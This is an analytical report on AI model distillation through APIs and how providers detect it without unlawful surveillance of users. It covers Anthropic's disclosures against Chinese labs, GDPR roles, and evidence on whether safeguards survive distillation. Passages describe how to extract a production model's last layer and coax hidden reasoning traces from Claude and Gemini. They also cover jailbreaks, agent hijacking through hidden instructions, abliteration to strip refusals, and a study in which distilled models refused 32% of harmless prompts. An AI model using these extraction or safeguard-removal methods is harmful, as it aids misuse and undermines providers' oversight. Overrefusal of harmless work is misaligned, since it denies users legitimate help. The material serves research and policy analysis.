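# Detecting model distillation attempts without unlawful surveillance of users

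## How distillation through an API works

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to turn large, expensive models into small, cheap ones, but it also works on somebody else's model. The companies that run the most capable models, the providers, usually keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send prompts and receive answers. A customer who stores enough answers can train a competing model on them, often in breach of the provider's terms. American providers have complained of this throughout 2026, mainly about Chinese developers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that these developers' use of distillation is still broadening.

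A distiller is a person or company that distils a model against its provider's terms. To find one, the provider has to examine its traffic, nearly all of which comes from people who are not distilling. Their prompts may contain medical questions, unpublished code or letters about third parties. How much must a provider learn about all its users to find a few distillers, and when is that lawful?

### Teacher and student

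Cristian Buciluă and colleagues proposed in 2006 to train a small model to match the predictions of a large group of models, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues named the method "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In their version, the student learns to match all the probabilities that the teacher assigns, whereas ordinary training would show it only the correct label. For example, if the teacher gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "dog", 0.09 for "wolf" and almost nothing for "lorry", the student learns that dogs resemble wolves more than lorries, which the label "dog" alone could not teach it.

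Training on a teacher model's probabilities can greatly improve a student model. In a speech-recognition experiment by Hinton's group, a model trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels classified 44.5% of the test frames (short slices of sound) correctly. A model trained on the same 3% with the teacher's probabilities as targets classified 57.0% correctly, close to the 58.9% achieved by a model trained on all the data. The teacher had also trained on the other 97%, and the student learned much of what the teacher had learned there from its probabilities.

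A customer of a commercial API usually gets text and at most a few probabilities, so the student model learns by imitating answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai et al., 2026) defines the student's training objective as an average over all collected pairs of a prompt q and an answer x. For a language model, the term for each pair can be −log p(x | q), where p is the probability the student gives the teacher's answer. Training adjusts the student until this average is small, so that the student gives the teacher's answers a high probability.

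The average does not depend on which account collected which exchange (one prompt and its answer). A distiller with 500 accounts and 200 exchanges on each has as much to train on as one who sends 100,000 prompts from a single account. The single account stands out by its volume, but each of the 500 may look like an ordinary customer, which is why Diao and colleagues treat them as the harder threat.

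### The steps of a campaign

A distiller first chooses which capability to copy. Copying a single skill takes far fewer prompts than copying a model's general ability, which requires prompts from a broad range of subjects, so a distiller gets the most for its money by concentrating on a valuable skill. The issue brief *Adversarial Distillation*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding with tools, image interpretation, and general reasoning as common targets.

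The distiller then needs prompts. People can write them by hand, or a program can produce thousands from one template by changing the dataset, the bug or the theorem. The distiller's software sends the prompts to the API and stores the responses. The most useful part of a response is often the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer, because it shows the student model how to reach a result. Many providers hide these traces, so distillers look for other ways to get the reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked the company's model, Claude, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

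The distiller then filters the collected answers to remove duplicates, mistakes and refusals. The teacher can do some of this filtering. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the American think tank CNAS, treats data cleaning as a separate use of the teacher. The distiller uses the remaining answers for fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already has a general command of language.

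A distiller can also use the teacher as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem many times, and a score for each attempt determines which behaviour the training strengthens. A short program can check a sum, but CNAS points out that it takes a highly capable model to judge whether a whole codebase has been moved into another programming language with every feature intact. So the distiller sends the student's attempts to the teacher with a marking scheme, and trains the student on the marks. The teacher need not solve any of the problems, so a detector that looks only for long worked solutions would miss this kind of distillation.

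Distillation uses modest amounts of data by industry standards. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's disclosure came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, or roughly 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The research group Epoch AI puts the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at 6.4 billion tokens. At Lambert's rate, a distiller could collect that much in 250,000 to 700,000 exchanges, which would be hard to notice among the requests of a service with millions of users.

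### Weights, parts of weights and behaviour

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the file that holds them has an exact copy of the model, but getting the file takes a break-in or an insider. Customers of an API can only query the model and see its outputs, but they can try to use those outputs to copy its behaviour or parameters. Researchers call any such attempt model extraction. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) includes both distillation through an API and the recovery of parameters in this category.

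Parameters can leak through an API. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. In this layer, a language model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W to produce one score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. One of the models they tested in preparation had 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096. All possible lists of scores therefore lie in a space of only h dimensions, and an attacker who collects more than h of them will find that each new list is a linear combination of earlier ones. The point at which this starts reveals h, and a standard matrix decomposition then yields W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

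The APIs of the time returned the probabilities of only the top few tokens, but they also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used this to bring a few tokens into the top results with each query and reconstruct the full list of probabilities. They found a hidden dimension (h) of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers saw no obvious way to extract more than the last layer, and no immediate practical use for that layer alone.

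One of their points about defences applies equally to distillation. A provider can limit suspicious queries per account, but an attacker can escape the limit by using many accounts. A limit across accounts requires pooling all users' queries, which they warned can create significant privacy risks.

The teacher's weights stay with the provider during distillation. The student has its own weights, perhaps in a different architecture, and resembles the teacher only in behaviour, most closely on the kinds of task for which the distiller collected answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

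Securing the weights file therefore protects only part of its value. Customers pay for what a model can do, and the owner can charge a premium as long as nobody else can offer the same capabilities for less. A competitor with a good enough student model can offer them for less without having paid for the original research. Diao and colleagues add that this weakens the incentive to invest in such research.

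How much value providers lose this way is uncertain. CNAS infers from the effort Chinese companies put into distillation that it must be worthwhile, but concedes that measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, is more doubtful, and observes that DeepSeek, whose models are among China's strongest, made far fewer exchanges than the other two companies Anthropic named. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because a small number of exchanges may help a great deal if the company uses them to grade the student model's outputs.

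### Why one prompt proves little

Most distillation breaks no rule. Providers distil their own large models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for making custom versions of its models this way. The Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop Olmo 3, whose weights anyone can download. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk acknowledged at the Musk v. Altman trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and testified that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". In a September 2026 advisory, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale but also called distillation "a legitimate and useful technique", as quoted in Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026).

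Where the provider's terms forbid it, distillation is primarily a breach of contract. Sokhansanj argues against calling it theft. Anyone with an account can obtain ordinary answers, so they are hardly secret, and American copyright does not protect text without sufficient human authorship. A breach of terms is generally not a computer crime by itself either. Using false identities or trying to get around a ban is more serious and could fall under the American computer-crime statute.

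Legitimate and forbidden uses also look alike. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt similar to those in the campaigns, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, and Anthropic identified it as part of a campaign only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every method in its brief has benign uses. A software firm that asks a strong model to grade its support chatbot's replies sends much the same request as a distiller who uses the model as a grader.

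*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats detection as traffic monitoring. One query may carry only a weak signal, but the signal accumulates over a traffic window, a batch of prompts that the detector evaluates together. This reduces privacy because the provider must keep the prompts, or something computed from them, long enough to compare them. If the distiller uses many accounts, the provider must make that comparison across customers.

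### What a provider can observe

CNAS sorts the available signals into four groups. These signals depend largely on whether the customer accesses the model directly or through a proxy reseller, which resells access through accounts it controls.

| Signal | What the provider sees of a direct customer | What it sees through a proxy reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | The full text | The full text |
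| Identity | Email address, payment card, billing address, age of the account | Details of the reseller's accounts, which may be false |
| Network | IP address, and whether it fits the registered country | The address of the reseller's server |
| Behaviour | Volume, repeated templates, a sudden switch to a newly released model | The same patterns, mixed with other customers' requests |

Request metadata is everything about a request other than its text. A provider that also supplies a program for the user's computer may be able to read more, such as the machine's time zone or the address to which the program sends its requests. A model's developer may see much less when customers use the model through a cloud company. For example, requests to Claude through Amazon's cloud service go to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer.

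Providers cannot see what happens to an answer after they deliver it. Training takes place on the distiller's machines, and the same answers could equally be used to test a product or fill a website, so the provider has to infer the purpose. Semafor reported in July 2026 that OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to look for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

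Some training data comes from people using a model for their own work. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a Chinese market in which students, professors, programmers and hobbyists buy cheap access to Claude from proxy resellers. Each request leaves the full prompt and answer on the reseller's server, and the reseller could sell these logs. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, presents their sale to model makers as a fact, but he draws on Qian, who calls systematic resale unverified. Qian did find several openly circulating datasets of Claude's reasoning whose origin was unclear. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers buying other people's conversations harder to stop than collecting data directly. A provider that read every such conversation could correctly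 conclude that the user was writing an essay or fixing a bug, and so find no sign of distillation.

### How often a detector is wrong

A detector's true positive rate is the share of distillation traffic that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent traffic that it flags. The chance that a flagged customer is a distiller depends on both rates and on how rare distillers are.

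In a hypothetical case, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% checks 100,000 traffic windows, 100 of them from distillers. It flags 90 of the distillers' windows and 999 of the other 99,900, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Each false alarm may expose a customer's prompts to a human reviewer or lead to the customer losing an account.

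### Personal data, controllers and processors

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to such checks when they involve personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Names and card numbers clearly qualify, and a prompt may contain personal data about people who have never used the model. IP addresses are a less obvious case, on which the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Breyer.

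The controller is the party that decides why and how to use personal data. It needs a legal basis for each use and is accountable for that use to regulators and to the people whose data it uses.

A processor handles personal data for a controller and on the controller's instructions. When a clinic sends patients' letters through an API for translation, the clinic is normally the controller and the API provider is its processor. If the provider then searches the letters for signs of distillation to protect its own model, it is acting for its own purpose. It is then likely to count as a controller for that search, and it needs its own legal basis for reading the letters.

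## Do safeguards survive distillation? The CAISI tests

American providers defend searching for distillers partly on safety grounds. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep its teacher's safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. If so, detection protects the public as well as the provider's revenue, which could justify inspecting users' prompts more closely than revenue alone would. There is plenty of evidence that some Chinese models have weak safeguards, but evidence on whether distillation weakened them is scarcer and mixed.

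### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the Department of Commerce. It has since become NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it published its reports on Chinese models under the old name. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. In one test, evaluators made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

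CAISI also tested agents, which are models that act through tools such as an email account. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login credentials.

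Two later CAISI evaluations did not test safeguards. In December 2025 CAISI reported on the capabilities and censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and in May 2026 it reported on the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, did much better than DeepSeek's models had. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators sent it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. They then repeated the requests using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded. But GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese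 models in the test. It also refused none of the ten tasks that had no openly malicious wording but involved developing a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. An article in Just Security calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak", which is hard to reconcile with these results.

Also in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. They ran only cyber tests and switched off the American models' outer filters to measure full capability, so the results can't be used to compare how often the models refuse requests.

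Safeguard test results depend heavily on how the tester asks. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple bypass.

### Finished models and unknown causes

CAISI compared finished products, so a developer that did little safety training would get a result like DeepSeek's even if it had never collected an answer from an American model. The assessment of GLM-5.2 does not mention distillation, and the public cannot tell how much each of these models learned from which teacher. DeepSeek accounted for a small share of the exchanges in Anthropic's disclosure, so the amount of distillation does not obviously explain its poor result.

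The test conditions also differed. In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models with their providers' filters and the Chinese models without any added filters. This comparison is sensible for a company deciding whether to install a Chinese model on its own servers, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves. In the 2025 evaluation, CAISI also ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service did not affect the results.

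To isolate the effect of distillation, an experimenter has to compare the student's refusals before and after training it on a teacher's answers.

### Training a student and measuring its refusals

Distillation cannot transfer a provider's filters to the student, because they are separate programs on the provider's servers. Refusals are part of the teacher's behaviour, so the student could learn them, but it trains only on answers to the prompts the distiller sent. If the distiller asked about mathematics and deleted the occasional refusal, nothing in the data directly teaches the student to refuse a request for help making a weapon. Its response to such a request depends on its earlier training and how much the new training disturbs it.

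Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, found much weaker safeguards after distillation. They sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the answers, at a cost of about $12. By design, the training data contained no refusals. They then tested each model with 50 harmful prompts. Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 46% of them before the training and 86% after, compared with 66% for Meditron.

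The student was therefore less safe after distillation than before. But Meditron itself failed on two-thirds of the prompts, so it was a poor example of safe behavior. The comparison also does not separate the effect of Meditron's answers from the effect of fine-tuning on medical text in general. Fine-tuning on answers written by doctors might have weakened Llama's refusals just as much.

A safe teacher can give a very different result. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as teachers, and students from the same families. Earlier research had found that refusal in such models depends largely on one direction in their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. König and colleagues weakened the teachers' refusals by subtracting different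 multiples of that direction while the teachers answered harmless prompts, then trained a separate student on the answers from each setting. The table gives the share of 100 harmful test prompts that each model answered unsafely, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Strength of subtraction | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
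| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

Distillation on harmless answers from an intact teacher barely affected the students' refusals. Distillation from a weakened teacher made the students less safe, even though every prompt in their training data was harmless. At the strongest setting, the Qwen student's rate rose by 54 percentage points over the control student's, while the teacher's rate rose by 88 points, so about 61% of the change passed to the student. The share for Llama was 32%.

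These students each learned from at most 1,000 answers, compared with 25,000 in the medical experiment, which may be one reason their refusals survived. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that the choice of prompt template could make this worse. *DART* (2026), a study of models that judge when differences between demographic groups matter, reports that one student acquired its teacher's reasoning but not its restraint.

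Other properties can improve. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a reasoning teacher leaked information in about 50% of cases in a privacy test, compared with 97% for ordinary instruction-trained models. But the distilled models were too cautious in an ethics test, refusing 32% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models.

Developers can also distil refusals on purpose. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, yet the student learned the safety behaviour without the excessive refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026) shows that this can work between model families, but that it can also weaken reasoning. Safety data from a small Qwen model raised a small DeepSeek model's average safety score by 14.3 percentage points, but training on the DeepSeek model's data lowered the Qwen model's reasoning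 score by 22.6 points. A distiller who wants a teacher's reasoning skills has little incentive to accept such a loss.

### Subliminal learning

In König's experiment, harmless answers changed the students' refusals through subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described and named in 2025. In their best-known demonstration, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student tended to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

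Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student sharing a base model. In a simplified version of the argument, both start with weights θ, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its love of owls. On a prompt about numbers, Δ shifts the teacher's outputs by roughly JΔ, where J is the matrix of how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce its squared error against those outputs, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this movement and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's change or not at all, and may acquire the love of owls by training on numbers. If the student has a different base, its weights play different roles and the argument fails.

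Experiments broadly support this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on number lists and compared them with controls whose teachers had no favourite animal. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of the students named the target animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. Between two different architectures, only 14% of the students exceeded every control, by a median of 2.5 points. Transfer can therefore occur without a shared base, and it was large for a few pairs of unrelated models, but it is usually far weaker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between the larger OLMo and Qwen models.

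The training method matters as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to it and leaving its original weights unchanged. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. In one of its tests, a student trained with the smallest LoRA addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights retrained. But full retraining also passed on the preference when the researchers supplied far more data, which a large distillation campaign would have.

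A company that distils Claude or GPT-6 starts from its own base model, so it cannot count on its student picking up the teacher's refusals indirectly from answers about code or mathematics. König's figures are for students from the teacher's own family, so they are weak evidence about such a company. Ordinary prose may transfer more of a teacher's traits than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe experiments where a teacher's preferences passed between model families through filtered answers to everyday instructions, apparently because subtle traces of the preferences remained in the text. No comparable experiment shows a full set of refusals transferring that way.

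### What the safety argument supports

The argument is weak for a closed student, which runs only on its developer's servers. Distillation does not supply the safeguards, and it may erode some that the student already had, but the developer can afterwards train the student to refuse and put filters around it. It would face the same choice if it had built the model without a teacher. CAISI's figures are not conclusive about how such companies choose in practice, because CAISI avoided the developers' own APIs when it tested GLM-5.2 and its Chinese rivals, and it warned that tests through those APIs might give different results, especially on safeguards.

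Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters and remove its refusals, for example by "abliteration", which edits the weights to suppress the refusal direction that König and colleagues manipulated. CAISI notes that users who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust. Even if the student learned all of its teacher's refusals, they would therefore offer little protection against a determined user. The danger comes from the model's capabilities, and distillation adds to that danger only as far as it makes the student better at dangerous tasks than its developer could have made it otherwise. Kimi K3's success in the simulated network attack shows that such capabilities now exist in models intended for open release, but nobody has measured how much of them came from distillation.

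This affects how much intrusion a provider can justify on safety grounds. European law weighs a provider's interests against those of its users, and a safety interest should count for more when the monitoring is likely to prevent a specific harm. A provider has a fairly strong case for examining coordinated attempts to extract exploit-development skills for a model that its developer will publish. It has a much weaker safety case for searching everyone's conversations for signs that a competitor is copying how its model summarises documents.

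## Linking accounts to a laboratory: Anthropic's 2026 disclosure

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. Anthropic's report describes how it linked the accounts to each other and to the three companies, which gives some idea of how much a provider can learn about its customers.

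| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Basis for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, control of a computer, image interpretation | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
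| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach within days, so Anthropic would not have detected most of them from volume alone.

### Patterns in the prompts

Anthropic lists three hallmarks of distillation in the text: highly repetitive structure, heavy concentration on a few subjects, and content valuable for training a model. None is suspicious by itself. Any business that builds an app on Claude sends the same block of instructions with every request, and a tax-software firm asks mostly about tax. But an ordinary business has little reason to spread one task over hundreds of accounts, as the senders of the data-analyst prompt did.

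Requests for reasoning traces are a more specific signal, and Anthropic has built a detector for them. DeepSeek sent prompts asking for the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to extract reasoning traces later in its campaign. But a teacher who wants worked solutions for an answer key would ask for much the same thing.

DeepSeek's accounts also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic inferred that DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these topics. The inference is plausible, but Anthropic had to analyse the political content of prompts to make it. Journalists and dissidents write about the same subjects, so a detector that used this signal would also flag people for their political interests.

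### Signals that connect accounts

Anthropic compared accounts' behaviour and metadata to find out which ones belonged together. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, and some shared payment methods. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, in which software spreads requests across many accounts to finish faster and avoid drawing attention to any one account. IP addresses can also link accounts, for example when several use the same server. Anthropic also uses "behavioural fingerprinting", which generally means profiling how an account uses a service and looking for other accounts with similar profiles, but it has not explained how its version works.

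Weak signals can add up to strong evidence, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds after the evidence = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is how many times as common a signal is among distillers as among other customers. In a hypothetical case, about one in a thousand groups of accounts belongs to a distiller. A shared template is 10 times as common in distillers' groups as in others, synchronised timing is 20 times as common, and a shared payment card is 50 times as common. For a group with all three signals, the product is 10,000, which turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

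This multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent within each kind of group. Employees of one firm often share a payment card, an office network, working hours and a collection of prompts, so once the provider has seen the shared card, the other signals may add almost no evidence. With the card alone, the odds in the example are 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. A provider that treated the signals as independent would be far too confident about such a firm.

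Accounts from university departments and start-ups can look similar to those of distillers. Anthropic found that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. It has since made verification for those programmes stricter, which means extra checks for honest applicants too.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. This switch is modest evidence, because many legitimate customers also rush to try new models. A match between the traffic and a product that had not yet come out is stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the dates needed to check it.

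In some cases, industry partners told Anthropic that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic's report mentions no other outside confirmation. The value of this confirmation depends on whether the partners reached their conclusions independently, since Anthropic also sends technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. A partner that searched its logs for IP addresses supplied by Anthropic could confirm that the addresses were active on its platform, but that search would not test whether they belonged to a distiller.

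### Proxy networks and their other customers

The companies got around the regional restrictions through proxy resellers. Anthropic calls the resellers' networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. The networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

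Account linking is less useful when a reseller mixes a distiller's requests with those of other customers. The payment card, the server and the load-balancing software all belong to the reseller, so the provider can use them to link the 20,000 accounts to one operator but not to identify which requests come from a distiller. For that, it has to rely mainly on the prompts themselves, which means examining the text of people whose only connection to the distiller is that they bought access from the same reseller.

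According to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, these customers include start-ups as well as the students, programmers and hobbyists whom Qian described. Resellers offer them more reliable access than their own accounts, which Anthropic often suspends without warning, according to users on Chinese social media. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told WIRED that the company uses a range of detection systems, including identity verification, and works to disrupt proxy networks.

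Anthropic can close a reseller's accounts for breaking its regional restrictions without proving distillation. The reseller's customers then lose their access and perhaps money they paid in advance. Because they have no account with Anthropic, it is also hard for them to contest a ban or find out whether anyone has read their prompts.

Mixed traffic also makes the published totals uncertain. Anthropic did not explain how it separated distillation from the resellers' other traffic. If it counted everything a suspicious account sent, the totals include exchanges from uninvolved users. It probably missed some distillation if it counted only the prompts it recognised as such.

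Later disclosures involved other groups of bystanders. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories secretly sent their own customers' prompts, including sensitive military and government data, to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. These customers had not chosen to use Claude, yet Anthropic learned enough about their prompts to describe the data as sensitive.

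Distillers also used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). A shared card may therefore belong to a theft victim, and an account that sends distillation traffic may belong to an honest customer whose key was stolen.

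### From an account to a named person

Anthropic linked accounts to individuals as well as companies. It used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not name these people or say which metadata it used.

Metadata can reveal a name when someone pays with a personal card, connects from an employer's network, or uses client software that transmits a username they also use on a public website. To match an account to a profile, the provider also needs information from outside its own logs. Anthropic had to compare its records with what senior Moonshot employees had published about themselves.

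The provider holds similar metadata about its other customers. If it can identify a researcher behind an account opened with false details, it may also be able to identify a whistleblower, or a patient who asked about an illness under an invented name. Whether European law allows a provider to keep and combine such data depends partly on when the data count as personal, which was the question in Breyer.

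Matching an account to an employee does not prove that the employer ran a campaign. Academics, and engineers at several Chinese technology companies, told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code, so it would be surprising if nobody at Moonshot used it. The evidence is much stronger if the employee's account sent the same templates as hundreds of others and at coordinated times. Anthropic did not disclose how many accounts it matched to a person, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 3.4 million it attributed by identifying employees and how much by linking accounts to each other.

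### The accusation against Alibaba

Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter of 10 June 2026 to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee. The company alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

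This comes to about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A daily limit per account low enough to stop such a campaign would also restrict many ordinary customers, which helps explain why providers want to link accounts.

Alibaba had no comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, and an Anthropic spokesperson declined to discuss specifics. In its letter, Anthropic asked the government to penalise companies that distil American models and to clarify antitrust rules so that AI companies could share more information about such attempts. It also repeated its support for export controls on advanced chips. Existing controls would not have prevented the campaign. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told Fortune (Osmonbekov,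 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ThePrint, Anthropic attributed distillation in this period to seven laboratories based in China, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* that the figure for Alibaba had risen to 151 million exchanges between May and July, out of nearly 200 million in five campaigns. If this is the campaign described in the June letter, the first count was a poor guide to its size, because either the traffic grew sharply after 5 June or the count missed much of it.

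### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had made a similar complaint on 12 February, in a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI's internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had hidden the origin of their requests by sending them through third-party routers, which pass requests on. DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect answers from American models automatically. OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers.

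According to Just Security, the memo corroborates the pattern Anthropic described. It makes the accusation against DeepSeek more credible because a second provider reported similar behaviour on a different service. But the public parts of the memo contain nothing comparable about Moonshot or MiniMax, and OpenAI did not publish its review either.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's memo, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini model. The prompts told Gemini to keep its "thinking content" in the user's main language, apparently to make it reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google took the wide range of questions as a sign that someone wanted to copy the model's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected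 the reasoning traces.

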